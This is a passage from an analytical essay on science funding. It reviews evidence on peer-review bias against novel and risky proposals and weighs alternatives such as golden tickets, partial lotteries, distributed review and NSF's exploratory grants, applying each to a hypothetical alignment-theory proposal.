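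In *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, a review of 105 papers, Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding (2018) rate the evidence for a bias against innovative research only as "suggestive" in their summary table, which they define as too little to draw a clear conclusion. People often cite the review as settling the matter, and its abstract does state that the strongest evidence on the effectiveness of peer review indicates such a bias. Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding give a higher rating to the evidence that scores vary considerably between reviewers and that scores predict later performance weakly. The main data they describe on novelty appear to come from the medical-school experiment, so the review adds little independent confirmation.

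Reviewers seem to mark down highly novel proposals in some competitions, but the evidence does not show that they do so in all competitions or that they penalize moderate novelty.

### Risk at NIH

The evidence on risk is firmer than the evidence on novelty, mainly because there is much more of it. In *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025) tested whether investigators who had taken more risks in one grant term were less likely to get the next. They used 103,164 terms of funding under the R01, NIH's standard research grant, between 1980 and 2015. When a term ends, the holder can compete for another, and about 45 percent of these grants won renewal.

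Researchers have no agreed way to measure risk in science, so the study calculated four proxies from the papers that each grant had produced.

| Proxy | What it measures | Gap in renewal rate between the riskiest and safest tenths |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme outcomes | Distance between the citation ranks of the grant's most and least cited papers | 9.5 points |
| Disruption | How far later papers cite the grant's most disruptive paper without also citing that paper's sources | 11.1 points |
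| Pivoting | Share of keyword pairs that are new to the investigator, compared with the previous five years | 6.9 points |
| Standing out | Share of keyword pairs that no other project funded through the same review panel and NIH institute used that year | 4.0 points |

Riskier grants did worse on all four proxies. The comparison controls for the investigator's age, sex, degree, citations and earlier NIH funding, the institution's funding, and the grant's year, length and review panel. Also controlling for the number and quality of papers narrows some of the gaps but does not remove them. The proxies overlap little, so their agreement is reassuring.

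The study has some large gaps, which Azoulay and Greenblatt mostly point out themselves. They could not see renewal applications or reviewers' scores, so an investigator who never applied for renewal looks the same as one the panel rejected. They also had no data on people who failed to get a first grant. If panels also turn away risky work at that stage, the true penalty is larger than their estimate. They describe their results as correlations and do not claim causation.

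Another difficulty is that the proxies are based on how the work turned out, which reviewers may dislike for other reasons. An investigator counts as pivoting if their papers depart from the approved plan, but a panel could reasonably wonder whether the plan had failed. Azoulay and Greenblatt checked this by separating out the grants whose original abstract already departed from the investigator's earlier work. The penalty for pivoting was about the same for these grants as for the rest, so panels seem to penalize investigators even when they announced the change of direction in advance.

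They also measured novelty, as the share of keyword pairs that had first appeared in PubMed within the previous three years. Grants with more of these pairs were more likely to be renewed, by about as much as risk reduced their chances. The medical-school experiment found the opposite effect for novelty, but it used a different measure. In the experiment, a novel pair had never been published, so reviewers were judging an untested idea. At NIH, a novel pair could be up to three years old, so the grant holder might have been working on a fashionable new topic and had already published results on it. The two findings can both be true if reviewers distrust a new topic until it has produced results and welcome it afterward.

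A project can also be novel without being very risky, or the reverse. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed in the early 1980s that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, the idea was very novel, but the test was straightforward. They found the bacteria in patients, and Marshall swallowed some and developed gastritis. Proposal A may be risky but not very novel, because many people have already tried to say what a goal is, and A's author could easily fail.

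### Are the low scores mistakes?

A low score for a novel proposal is a mistake only if the proposal deserved a higher one. Showing that requires comparing the scores with what the research later produced.

Across all kinds of NIH research, review scores do help predict a grant's results. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* reports an analysis of about 130,000 NIH grants, in which a score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 19 percent fewer high-impact papers and 14 percent fewer patents. The analysis compared applicants with similar publication records, grant histories and institutions, so reviewers had apparently learned something from the proposals that they could not have learned from the applicants' CVs.

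Review scores barely predict citations among the best-scoring grants, which are the ones a panel has to choose between. In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the same data, keeping only the 102,740 grants with scores in the best fifth because NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Within this group, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. A random grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a random grant from the less-cited half about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible score, 334 produced no citations.

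Part of this decline is expected, because any predictor does worse over a narrow range. Height, for example, is a poor predictor of skill among professional basketball players. The decline is still a problem, since panels have to choose within that narrow range. The two analyses are compatible, because panels can recognize weak proposals and perhaps the top 2 percent but have little ability to rank those between 2 and 20 percent. Even their success with the top 2 percent may partly reflect fame, if well-known scientists attract both good scores and citations. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the best fifth and let chance or the agency's priorities decide among them.

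None of this shows whether reviewers underrate novel work. A panel could predict citations fairly well on average and still be wrong about the most unusual tenth of its proposals. Citations are also a biased measure of novel work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan point out that novel research has a better chance of a major impact but also a higher risk of failure, and that its impact can take longer to appear. Counting citations too soon would therefore make panels that neglected such work look more accurate than they were.

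Azoulay and Greenblatt tried a more direct test. If a panel holds risky grants to a higher standard than safe ones, the risky grants it approves should do better. Among renewed grants, patents cited papers from the riskier ones more often on all four proxies for risk. For the extreme-outcomes proxy, however, the result reversed once they adjusted for how productive the first term had been. They conclude that the penalty is probably excessive.

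The conclusion is plausible, but the test doesn't establish it. Even if panels held both groups to the same standard, risky grants might earn more patent citations on average because of a few great successes. Detecting a double standard would require comparing the weakest risky grants that a panel accepted with the weakest safe ones, and nobody can identify those without the reviewers' scores. Patents are also ill-suited to measuring the success of a theory of goals.

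More fundamentally, none of these studies tracked what happened to rejected proposals, so they provide no direct count of false rejections. The two analyses of NIH scores and the study of renewals cover only work that NIH funded. The Swiss and Danish data include rejected applications, but the researchers did not trace what became of the ideas. Tracing them would often have turned up little. Boudreau and colleagues cite an estimate that between a third and a half of rejected proposals lead applicants to abandon that line of research.

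A penalty on novelty may also be partly right. Suppose reviewers at the invented agency, which funds three proposals like A and four like C, become warier of anything unfamiliar and fund, on average, half as many of each. The agency can then pay for three or four more projects like B. It makes more false rejections and fewer false awards. Whether that is a mistake depends on how much a good A is worth compared with a B, which no study of citations in medicine can settle.

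It is reasonable to suspect that panels are too hard on risky work, and to doubt that they can rank good proposals at all. But no one has proven the stronger claim that they regularly reject novel proposals that would have succeeded.

### New areas and new applicants

No study has tested whether panels behave this way in a field that has no paradigm. The nearest evidence is again from Azoulay and Greenblatt, who asked where the penalty for risk was largest. They reasoned that a funder may have good grounds for caution in a well-understood area, where reviewers can estimate what success would be worth. They argued that a funder should tolerate more risk in a new area, or with an applicant who has no record, because reviewers know much less about the possible value of the work and trying it is a way to find out.

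The reverse was true for two of the proxies, pivoting and standing out, where the penalties grew as the research became more novel. The penalties for extreme outcomes and disruption did not change detectably. First-time grant holders and those within ten years of finishing their training also faced heavier penalties on most of the proxies. Members of the National Academy of Sciences faced lighter penalties, although there were too few of them for a precise estimate.

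This result is closer to the situation of alignment theory than anything in the other studies, because it shows what happens as reviewers have less shared knowledge to rely on. The two proxies whose penalty grew also fit A's author fairly well, since someone who leaves physics to work on a definition of goals has changed subject and has few colleagues doing anything similar. If the pattern holds, A's author would face a larger penalty than an equally adventurous biologist.

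However, there are good reasons to hesitate before applying it. Even the newest area of NIH research belongs to a mature science. All these investigators had already won a grant, and NIH had a suitable panel to review them. The panel's members could judge an experiment by standards they had learned in training. Predicting what would happen to A means extending the trend far beyond the data.

The trend might not continue in the same direction either. In a mature field, a novel proposal departs from the approach that most reviewers accept. In a field with no such approach, a proposal has nothing to depart from, but reviewers may instead mark it down for belonging to a rival school. That penalty would vary from panel to panel, while a penalty for novelty would apply on any panel. Changing the reviewers could therefore solve the problem of rival schools, but the medical-school experiment suggests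 that it would do little about a dislike of novelty, since experts and outsiders there shared it.

### Why the usual measures do not fit proposal A

These studies would be hard to repeat in alignment theory because their measures of novelty and risk depend on a large, indexed literature.

Judging novelty by keyword pairs could easily make C look more novel than A. A's keywords might be "goal", "agent" and "machine learning", which researchers have been combining for decades. The new part of A is its definition, and the keywords would be the same if the definition were worthless. C's author, meanwhile, is free to bring in thermodynamics and ecology. Boudreau and colleagues acknowledge in their draft that a fixed vocabulary misses entirely new categories of idea. They think this is a minor problem in medicine, where the broader headings should cover most advances, but a theorist who is trying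 to introduce a new category may find no heading for it.

Measures that use reference lists have a similar weakness. Ayoubi and colleagues counted a combination of journals as novel only if 20 later papers reused it within five years. That threshold is easy to meet in biology, but alignment theory has few researchers, and some of their work appears as online posts that journal databases leave out. A very good idea could miss the threshold because the field has too few people to write 20 papers.

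Azoulay and Greenblatt needed at least 20 other funded abstracts from the same panel, institute and year to calculate how far a grant stands out, and alignment theory is very unlikely to have that many. Their measure of pivoting would transfer best because it compares researchers with their own past work, but someone would first have to assign the keywords it uses.

Measuring success by citations has the same problem. Even if every researcher working on A's question adopted A's definition, A's paper might collect fewer citations than a routine paper from proposal B, because far more people work on language models than on the theory of agency. A funder that judged its past decisions by citations would then conclude it had been right to prefer B.

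An experiment could avoid these measures by giving theorists from several schools a mix of sound and empty proposals, with names removed, and recording how often the theorists told them apart. The empty proposals would be easy to write, but the experimenters would first have to agree on which theory proposals are sound.

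## Combining the votes of reviewers who disagree

An agency with three opinions of a proposal has to turn them into one decision, usually by averaging the scores. A proposal that every reviewer thinks is fairly good can get the same average as one that some think excellent and others worthless. Proposal A is likely to divide its reviewers in this way.

### Why theorists should disagree more than chemists

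Two chemists may score the same plan differently because one spotted a flaw the other missed, or because one is a harsher marker. Alignment theorists can differ for these reasons too, and also because they disagree about what would count as progress. Other things being equal, reviewers should therefore disagree most in fields without shared standards.

*Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes level noise from pattern noise, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his co-authors. Level noise comes from reviewers who mark everything low, and pattern noise from reviewers who are harsh on one sort of proposal and generous to another. An agency can correct for level noise by adjusting each reviewer's scores to a common average. This does not correct for the pattern noise that rival schools produce, because a theorist who marks down a rival school's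 proposal may be generous to the next one and so have a normal average.

Hesselberg and colleagues analyzed 134,991 reviews at four Norwegian funders. Consistently harsh or lenient reviewers accounted for only 3.1 percent of the variation in disagreement. Differences between applications accounted for 24.1 percent, and 55.2 percent was unexplained. Reviewers whom the funders picked for their subject knowledge disagreed slightly more than ordinary panel members, the opposite of what the team had predicted. An agency therefore can't count on reviewers with more subject knowledge to agree about A.

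There is also some evidence against the idea that shared standards produce agreement. An earlier study of the Austrian Science Fund found that reviews were more reliable in the humanities than in the biosciences, though biologists surely share more methods than literary scholars do. This may be partly because the study measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. It is high when applications vary a lot in quality, even if reviewers differ somewhat on each one. Still, the claim that alignment theorists would disagree more than other reviewers is inferred from Kuhn's account of rival schools, not measured.

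Agreement among reviewers is low even in established fields. Researchers commonly treat a reliability of 0.75 as good. According to Hesselberg and colleagues, the reliability of a single reviewer's score was 0.17 to 0.37 in an early study of NSF and 0.26 in Austria. At those levels, an agency would need 6 to 15 reviewers per application to reach 0.75. NSF has instead cut its minimum to two, and McKenzie (2026), in *FYI science policy briefs*, reports that in some cases only one of the two has to come from outside the agency. By the same calculation, the average of two reviewers' scores would have a reliability of about 0.29 to 0.54.

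### Experiments with NIH-style reviews

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 experienced reviewers assess 25 real applications using a copy of the NIH procedure. Two scores for the same application were, on average, no closer together than two scores for different applications. This result is less bad than it sounds because NIH had eventually funded all 25, so the reviewers were ranking good proposals against one another, which panels seem to do worst.

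The same difficulty appears in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, which sorted applications by whether they scored well enough to be fundable. Pairs of reviewers agreed on 81 to 82 percent of the poorer applications but only 33 to 35 percent of the top-scoring ones, whether or not the reviewers were experts. Part of the gap arises because the fundable range of the scale was much narrower than the unfundable range. But a real agency's scale also has a narrow fundable range, so a rule that requires every reviewer to approve will reject many applications that some of them think are excellent.

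Reviewers who see each other's scores move their own closer together. In *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, Lane and colleagues (2022) ran field experiments in two grant competitions with 369 reviewers. After reviewers had scored a project, the team showed them scores attributed to other reviewers, randomly making these higher or lower than their own. Reviewers lowered their scores more after seeing lower ones than they raised them after seeing higher ones. Those who saw lower scores also paid more attention to finding weaknesses.

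This makes panel discussion riskier for proposal A than it seems. A's one admirer may persuade the others, but is also likely to lower their own score after learning that the others disliked the plan. The asymmetry may be reasonable, since one fatal flaw can ruin a project with many virtues. But a low score from a reviewer in a rival school has the same effect, even if that reviewer identifies no flaw.

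### Rewarding disagreement

An agency could consider the spread of reviewers' scores as well as their average. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, asked 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants to imagine they were funders. Each researcher ranked four sets of four projects for funding, shown with real titles and abstracts and thirty invented reviewer scores.

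The average score mattered most. Raising it by one standard deviation increased a project's chance of being chosen by 18 percentage points. But the scientists also liked disagreement among reviewers, and a one-standard-deviation increase in the variance of the scores (the average squared distance from the mean) added 1.8 percentage points. They would accept an average 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance. For example, on a scale where 9 is best, one project averaged 6.5 with a variance of 2.3, and another averaged 6.3 with a variance of 9.5. The scientists' preferences put the second project ahead despite its lower average.

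Scientists' preference for projects that divided reviewers was stronger when the project was close to their own research. For projects far from it, they gave disagreement almost no weight. This is mildly encouraging for A, because experts in the medical-school experiment scored proposals close to their own work more harshly. The same people may be harsh as reviewers and yet willing, as funders, to back a proposal that divides other reviewers.

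Carson and colleagues then applied these preferences to four sets of scores, including those from Pier's and Lane's studies. This changed about 5 percent of funding decisions, or 10 percent using the preferences of the relative experts. In a separate experiment with 250 scientists, those who had to cut one project from their chosen portfolio tended to drop one with widely spread scores, so funders may tolerate less disagreement when money is short.

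There are several reasons not to base a rule for alignment theory on this. Only about 9 percent of the scientists contacted finished the experiments, and their choices had no consequences. They also saw thirty scores per project, but with only three reviewers, one careless reader can produce as much spread as a real division between schools. Projects that split reviewers into two opposed camps, as A might, won no extra support, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a moderate preference for or against such projects.

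Most importantly, the experiment measured what scientists would fund without testing whether their choices would be right. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* looked at 227 successful biomedical applications, most with about ten reviewers. Applications with better average scores earned more citations, but the amount of disagreement made no detectable difference, so the study does not support the idea that disagreement is a sign of hidden quality. However, because all 227 had won funding, the study could not include applications that one reviewer loved and the rest rejected.

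Rewarding spread could also invite strategic scoring. Carson and colleagues cite an account of NIH reviewers who inflated scores for projects they liked and lowered the scores of competitors. At the scientists' exchange rate between average score and variance, a reviewer could still hurt a competitor with a very low score, even though that score increases the spread. If three reviewers all give 7 and one of them switches to 1, the average falls to 5 and the variance rises to 8, so the adjusted score drops from 7 to 5.8.

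### One champion out of three

Instead of improving the average, a funder can let one enthusiastic reviewer decide. Suppose three reviewers read each proposal separately, and each has a 0.2 chance of strongly backing a proposal like A and a 0.02 chance of strongly backing one like C. If all three must back a proposal, A's chance of being funded is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent. If one backer is enough, A fails only when all three decline, so its chance is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. C's chance under the same rule is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6 percent.

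For the invented agency with 10 proposals like A and 40 like C, the expected results are:

| Strong backers required | Chance for A | Chance for C | As funded | Cs funded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.8% | 0.0008% | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Two of three | 10.4% | 0.1% | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| One | 48.8% | 5.9% | 4.9 | 2.4 |

The champion rule is the worst of the three at telling A from C. A is a thousand times as likely as C to pass under unanimity, but only about eight times as likely under the champion rule. However, unanimity funds so little that an agency using it would wait about twelve rounds for a single A. The champion rule leads to far fewer false rejections, but also to some false awards.

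Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how rarely reviewers back a C. In the example, each reviewer is ten times as likely to back an A as a C. If they were only three times as likely, as in the earlier example of this agency, each would back a C with a probability of about 0.067. Requiring one champion among three reviewers would then let through 7.5 Cs along with the same 4.9 As.

If reviewers can't tell As from Cs and each backs any proposal with a probability of 0.2, both types pass 49 percent of the time under the champion rule and 0.8 percent under unanimity. The agency funds about five As and twenty Cs, so four in five grants go to Cs, as they would in a lottery. No other voting rule would do better, because the reviewers have no information that distinguishes As from Cs.

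All these figures assume that the reviewers decide independently. If the three always agreed, A's chance would be 20 percent under every rule. Three reviewers from one school, or three who had read each other's scores first, would come close to this. A program officer using the champion rule should therefore choose reviewers from different schools and have them commit to a view before any discussion. But then a champion might support C before hearing that no result could contradict its claims. Letting champions hear the objections and then decide alone would be a reasonable compromise, though Lane's result suggests that some champions of A would also withdraw their support.

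### Golden tickets

In a limited version of the champion rule, the agency gives each reviewer one "golden ticket" to fund a proposal whatever the other reviewers think. The Villum Foundation, a private funder in Denmark, has used golden tickets in a program for unconventional ideas where reviewers don't see applicants' names. NSF considered a pilot some years ago in which a reviewer could have used a ticket once per funding cycle, according to the Good Science Project, a group that campaigns for changes in research funding.

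The limit affects few reviewers when they are discerning. Suppose 15 reviewers each read ten of the agency's fifty proposals, typically two As and eight Cs. With the original probabilities, about 9 percent of reviewers would find two or more proposals they strongly backed, and 54 percent would find none. The agency should let those who find none leave their tickets unused. If it expects everyone to use one, more than half the tickets will go to proposals that the reviewers using them don't strongly back.

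The limit does save money when reviewers can't tell As from Cs. Nearly 90 percent of reviewers would then find something to back, so the agency would fund at most about 13 proposals instead of 24, though four in five of the funded proposals would still be Cs.

The case for tickets rests partly on the belief that a single bad review does too much damage. In one analysis that Carson and colleagues quote, a negative review cut a highly rated proposal's chance of funding from around 55 percent to around 25 percent. Their own participants, however, gave good and bad scores roughly equal weight, and Carson and colleagues conclude that an agency could support riskier work by giving some weight to the spread of scores, without giving individual reviewers special power. Weighting the spread works less well when money is tight. If an agency funds only proposals that average 8 or more out of 9, a proposal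 with scores of 9, 9 and 4 is rejected. The two reviewers who favor it cannot score it any higher, but a ticket could still get it funded.

A ticket also lets a reviewer fund a friend, because the reviewer no longer has to persuade colleagues, as on an ordinary panel. Hiding applicants' names helps in a large field, but some branches of alignment theory have fewer than ten full-time researchers, and any competent reviewer would recognize the author from the first page. An agency could instead bar reviewers from using tickets on close colleagues and former students. It could also require the champion to sign an explanation of what they expect A to achieve, and publish it with the award, so that the champion has some reputation at stake. But barring close colleagues and former students would also exclude many of the reviewers best able to understand A.

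Tickets also give more power to whoever appoints the reviewers. An official who wanted a particular proposal to succeed would need only one sympathetic reviewer. Assigning proposals at random within a pool of qualified reviewers would make this harder.

### Partial lotteries

In a partial lottery, reviewers check every proposal for quality and the agency draws lots among those that pass. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used this method for its Explorer Grants, which are meant for unconventional ideas. Some funders leave less to chance, such as the Swiss National Science Foundation, which can draw lots among proposals that its panels cannot rank against each other.

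The argument for a draw rests on the NIH data on scores. If panels can't rank the best fifth of proposals, then funding the top half of that fifth is already close to a lottery, except that prejudices and fashions can influence the result. A draw also removes reviewers' incentive to score strategically among proposals that have clearly passed, because lowering a rival's score from excellent to good no longer changes its chances.

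But A can enter the draw only if it passes the quality check. If that check requires an established method or a measurable result, A will fail and the lottery will make things fairer only for proposals like B. In the earlier example, a panel approved 3 of the 10 As and 4 of the 40 Cs. Drawing lots among those seven proposals cannot fund the other seven As, which the panel rejected.

Loosening the check also has a drawback. Suppose it removes only proposals with a demonstrable flaw, so that 8 As and 20 Cs pass, and the agency can afford seven grants. Because a lottery gives every proposal that passes the same chance, it would select two As and five Cs on average, which is worse than the panel's three As and four Cs.

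The agency could instead admit a proposal to the draw if it has a champion, meaning at least one reviewer who strongly backs it. With the original probabilities, about five As and two or three Cs would enter the draw. If there were money for only four grants, close to three would go to As. Favoritism would be less useful because a reviewer could no longer guarantee a friend an award, but a lone admirer could still get a proposal into the draw. However, entry would depend entirely on reviewers who seldom admire C.

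### Distributed review

In distributed review, anyone who submits a proposal agrees to assess several others from the same competition, and the agency combines their rankings. The ALMA radio observatory in Chile allocates much of its observing time this way. NSF tried it in 2013 in a program on sensors, where each applicant had to review seven competing proposals.

The method supplies plenty of reviewers, which would help because two or three opinions aren't very reliable. It could also find people who understand A, since many of the applicants would be theorists. But the applicants would be competing for the same money, so each would have a reason to mark down strong rivals. NSF's trial tried to counter this by giving a small advantage to applicants whose rankings matched the group's. This discourages sabotage, but it also rewards reviewers for predicting the common opinion. An applicant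 who thought A was excellent and expected everyone else to dislike it would do better by ranking it low.

The applicants may also be poor judges. At the invented agency, four out of five of them wrote a proposal like C. Some might recognize a sound definition, but they would probably be no better at it than reviewers chosen for their own work. Distributed review seems better suited to a field like astronomy, where the typical applicant is competent, than to one where the agency mainly struggles to tell competent applicants from merely fluent ones.

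### NSF's planned experiments

In a memo of September 10, 2026, NSF's acting director said that the agency would try golden tickets and distributed review. *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science* (Stone, 2026) describes tickets as a way for individual reviewers to champion proposals that "may not survive panel consensus". Stone hopes they will bring out ideas that are too divisive for a committee, and attract better reviewers by giving them more independence. Distributed review is supposed to reduce administrative work and speed up decisions. Every funded proposal would still have to meet a standard of scientific rigor, so a ticket could help A only if "rigor" means that the argument holds together, not that the method is already accepted.

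Stone also announced an Office of Metascience in the memo. A month later, NSF described it as a testbed for studying how scientists respond to new ways of reviewing and funding research. The office is to publish its experiments and findings. NSF also agreed to work with UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder, on improving research review, among other subjects. Britain has had a metascience unit since 2024, and IFP's *Science agencies need metascience units* credits it with a pilot that made grant decisions three months faster.

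NSF probably won't have trial results for some time. Curry (2026), in *Meta Morsels 4*, reports that the office, directed by Jason Gallo, plans to start building research teams in early 2027. Gallo has promised independent evaluation and publication of all results, including negative ones.

Some researchers doubt that the office will be free to do this. Mary Feeney, a former NSF program director, said that such an office needs to be independent and trusted, and worried about a hidden political agenda (Zhang, 2026, *Researchers Skeptical of NSF Metascience Plan*). Her concern applies directly to golden tickets because they give so much power to the people who choose the reviewers.

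A fair trial would not be hard to design. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, has proposed that NIH give tickets to a random selection of its review groups and then track the novelty and impact of what they fund. The trial would show whether tickets change the choice of projects in medicine. Judging whether the change was an improvement is harder because there is no widely accepted and rigorous measure of the quality of scientific output, as *New Science's Report on the NSF* (Faherty, 2026) points out.

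The problem is worse in alignment theory because proposals like A are so hard to judge by citations and keywords. Berna Devezer, a professor at the University of Idaho whom Curry quotes, fears that a central metascience office will reshape science around "whatever can be readily measured and rewarded". An agency could reduce that danger by asking each champion, at the time of the award, to write down what A should achieve within three years, and later having theorists from other schools check whether it did.

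## Letting program officers decide: NSF's small exploratory grants

Since 1990 NSF has let its program officers award small grants for untested ideas without outside review, so a proposal like A only has to persuade one person.

### How NSF came to allow awards without outside review

In 1980 a task group of NSF's Advisory Council looked at creative proposals with a high risk of failure. Marc Rothenberg, NSF's historian, describes its report in Robohub's *Funding high risk proposals at the National Science Foundation* (2013). The group saw two obstacles: conservative peer reviewers, and program officers who were reluctant to back a likely failure while turning down likely successes for lack of money. Most of the group's suggestions were ways to encourage officers to use their discretion. NSF adopted none of them at the time.

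NSF's engineering directorate made the first attempt a few years later. Its head, Nam Suh, thought that anyone funding innovative work had to accept a few failed grants, and he let officers fund novel proposals without peer review. In 1989 NSF's director, Erich Bloch, had this pilot assessed. Wagner and Alexander report in *Evaluating transformative research programmes* that the assessors concluded peer reviewers would not have favored the projects, often because the ideas behind them were still undeveloped or untested.

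Bloch extended the scheme to the whole agency in a memo of August 1989, calling it Small Grants for Exploratory Research (SGER, pronounced "sugar"). Seiken described the early rules in *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. A grant could not exceed $50,000 or be renewed. Applications ran two to five pages and could cite no more than five of the applicant's publications. The money came from the officer's own program, which could spend at most 5 percent of its annual budget on SGER grants. NSF later raised the cap on each grant, but an officer who made an SGER award still had less to spend on ordinary ones. Bloch had dealt with the first of the task group's obstacles but not the second.

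Most awards began with a conversation between the officer and the researcher. Sometimes the officer started it, for instance by suggesting that a rejected applicant reapply with the most promising part of the plan. In 2005 NSF funded 76 percent of SGER proposals, more than three times its rate for reviewed proposals, because officers had discussed most of the ideas with the researchers before they applied.

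NSF replaced SGER with two kinds of grant, neither of which requires outside review. Rothenberg dates the change to 2009, while Wagner and Alexander date it to 2007. RAPID grants pay for urgent work, such as collecting data after a disaster. EAGER grants (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research) pay for early work on untested ideas.

### The SRI evaluation

NSF hired SRI International, a nonprofit research company, to evaluate SGER, and Wagner and Alexander led the project from 2007 to 2009. They interviewed 20 NSF program managers, surveyed more than 4,000 grant holders, of whom 80 percent replied, and traced citations and patents. NSF had spent $284 million on 4,972 SGER awards over 16 years. Wagner and Alexander put the average award at about $54,000, although their totals give about $57,000.

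A quarter of the grant holders said they had chosen SGER largely because they expected a review panel to find their idea too risky, too new to understand, too controversial or too contrary to accepted thinking. One of them studied honeybees and suspected that gene activity in a bee's brain affected its behavior. He had no experimental support for this and no access to genomics equipment, and he believed NIH would not pay for genetic work on bees. With an SGER grant he began to link one gene to the bees' daily rhythms, and the work that followed helped found sociogenomics, the study of how genes and social behavior affect each other. Another grant went to researchers who wanted to read DNA by passing it through a tiny pore, which nobody had yet suggested in a refereed paper. The program officer saw that the method could cut the time and cost of sequencing by "several orders of magnitude".

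Both ideas were untested, but any biologist could have said what would count as success. These cases are therefore better evidence about risky research than about research with no agreed measure of success. Wagner and Alexander list philosophy among the fields in which an advance began with an SGER grant, but they don't describe the case.

They had no fixed test for a "transformative" result either. They took the word to mean work that goes beyond accepted theory, models and methods and may open a new field. To find examples, they looked for promising projects in the survey answers and program managers' comments, then checked each project's importance through citations and other documents. They preferred grants made before 2002, since people usually recognize such results only in retrospect.

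The team initially expected about 10 percent of projects to have significant results and 1 percent to have spectacular ones. Wagner and Alexander report transformative results from more than 10 percent, and in one passage they describe these as spectacular successes that created whole new fields. Ten percent of the 4,972 awards is nearly 500, and it is hard to believe that so many created new fields, even if several contributed to the same one. If the figure counts merely significant results, it is roughly what the team expected. The article includes no tally showing which kind of result was counted.

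### Two readings of one success in ten

Advocates of reform see the figure as evidence of great success. Lang (2024), in *Small, Fast Grants at the National Science Foundation*, an essay for the Good Science Project, calls SGER "wildly effective". Lang also says that Wagner and Alexander defined their results rigorously, which somewhat overstates their rigor. Lang runs the Experiment Foundation, which makes small research grants, and wants public agencies to make many more.

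Wagner and Alexander also think that NSF should have used SGER more, but they infer that officers stayed cautious and chose projects that were likely to work. They cite a 2007 National Academies report which suggested that about 3 percent of research projects could be expected to have transformative results. They argue that a program for long shots that succeeds more than 10 percent of the time is probably not funding many of them.

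That inference is shaky, since the high success rate could be due to the officers' good judgment or to the evaluators' generous counting. Earlier in the same article, Wagner and Alexander write that the share of good and bad outcomes in such a program is "beyond quantification" and might be an absurd measure. Spending is better evidence of caution. When NSF reviewed SGER in 2001, the grants took up about 0.6 percent of the agency's operating budget, below the 5 percent it allowed.

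If the average grant was $54,000 and one in ten produced a transformative result, NSF spent $540,000 per transformative result. That would be very cheap, but the calculation doesn't measure how much the program contributed to those results.

Counting only the cost of the SGER grants leaves out the regular grants that followed. Two-thirds of the grant holders who replied had used their results in a regular proposal or planned to. Based on Wagner and Alexander's percentages, roughly 40 percent of those who replied had won a regular grant by the time of the survey. Suppose each regular grant cost $400,000 (an invented figure). A hundred SGER grants would then have cost $5.4 million and the 40 regular grants that followed another $16 million, so ten transformative results would have cost about $2.1 million each.

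Some of the successes would also have happened without these grants. The bee researcher already had NSF money for earlier work and might have found another way to pay for the new idea. Wagner and Alexander had no comparison group of similar researchers without a grant, so they couldn't estimate how often this was true.

Lang's case for expansion also assumes that future grants would do as well as the past ones in the calculation. If officers had already picked the safest proposals, the next hundred would do worse. At a success rate of 3 percent, each transformative result would cost $1.8 million before any follow-on grants. That might still be a good use of public money, but we can't establish that by multiplying the old success rate by a bigger budget.

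### Why officers use the power so little

When NSF introduced EAGER and RAPID, its director urged officers to spend up to 5 percent of their budgets on them. Lang examined the award data for the decade after Wagner and Alexander's article and found that officers had never come close. His policy memo *Micro-ARPAs* (2024) puts the two grants' combined share of NSF's grant money at about 2 percent in 2013 and barely over 1 percent in recent years. Even in 2020, when officers made many RAPID awards in response to COVID-19, the share stayed below 3 percent. EAGER awards did not surge that year, and in 2021 officers made fewer of them than in any year since 2010, according to Good Science Project's *Science Funders, High-Risk Research, and Apple Pie* (2023).

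The Good Science Project blames officers' unease about skipping peer review, and quotes a 2014 report in *Science* that gives the same reason. If an EAGER grant fails, the officer has no good reviews to point to, only their own opinion, and a single colleague asking "are you sure?" may be enough to put them off. Lang's explanation is that officers are busy and larger grants come first, though he admits that the evidence is anecdotal.

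If program officers make few of these awards because they are uneasy, senior officials should tell them that they expect such awards and will defend them, but if the problem is overwork, NSF needs staff who handle only these grants. Lang proposes the latter, with dedicated managers in each directorate and a separate fund of $50 million to $100 million a year. The surge in RAPID awards during the pandemic fits both explanations. It suggests that officers will readily skip outside review when everyone can see the reason, which fits unease slightly better, but the pandemic also made small grants a priority.

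Lang barely mentions another advantage of a separate fund. It would deal with the task group's second obstacle from 1980, because an officer would no longer have to turn down a safe proposal to pay for a risky one.

### What staff choose when they do choose

The evaluation of another NSF program, INSPIRE, comes closer to a fair comparison. NSF staff reviewed INSPIRE applications without an outside panel, but an applicant needed support from more than one directorate. Bobronnikov (2017), in *Evaluating a Grant Selection Process for NSF Inspire*, matched INSPIRE grants with similar grants from other NSF programs and had experts score 50 short research summaries without knowing which program each came from. The experts rated the INSPIRE projects significantly higher for risk and originality, but not for interdisciplinarity, which was a main aim of the program.

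Bobronnikov concludes that staff review was effective at selecting high-risk, high-reward projects. The experts' ratings support the claim that the projects were high-risk, but could not show whether they produced high rewards. The ratings also do not separate the effect of the staff's choices from that of the applicants' choices. Most INSPIRE grant holders expected ordinary review to reject their projects, so they had not sought funding that way. The staff may therefore have been choosing from a more adventurous set of proposals. If so, even a random selection from that set would have looked original.

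For alignment theory, the bigger gap is that originality does not distinguish A from C. An expert reading a one-page summary of C might well call it high-risk and unusual. INSPIRE is decent evidence that staff will fund strange proposals, but it doesn't show whether they can tell which ones are empty.

### More discretion since December 2025

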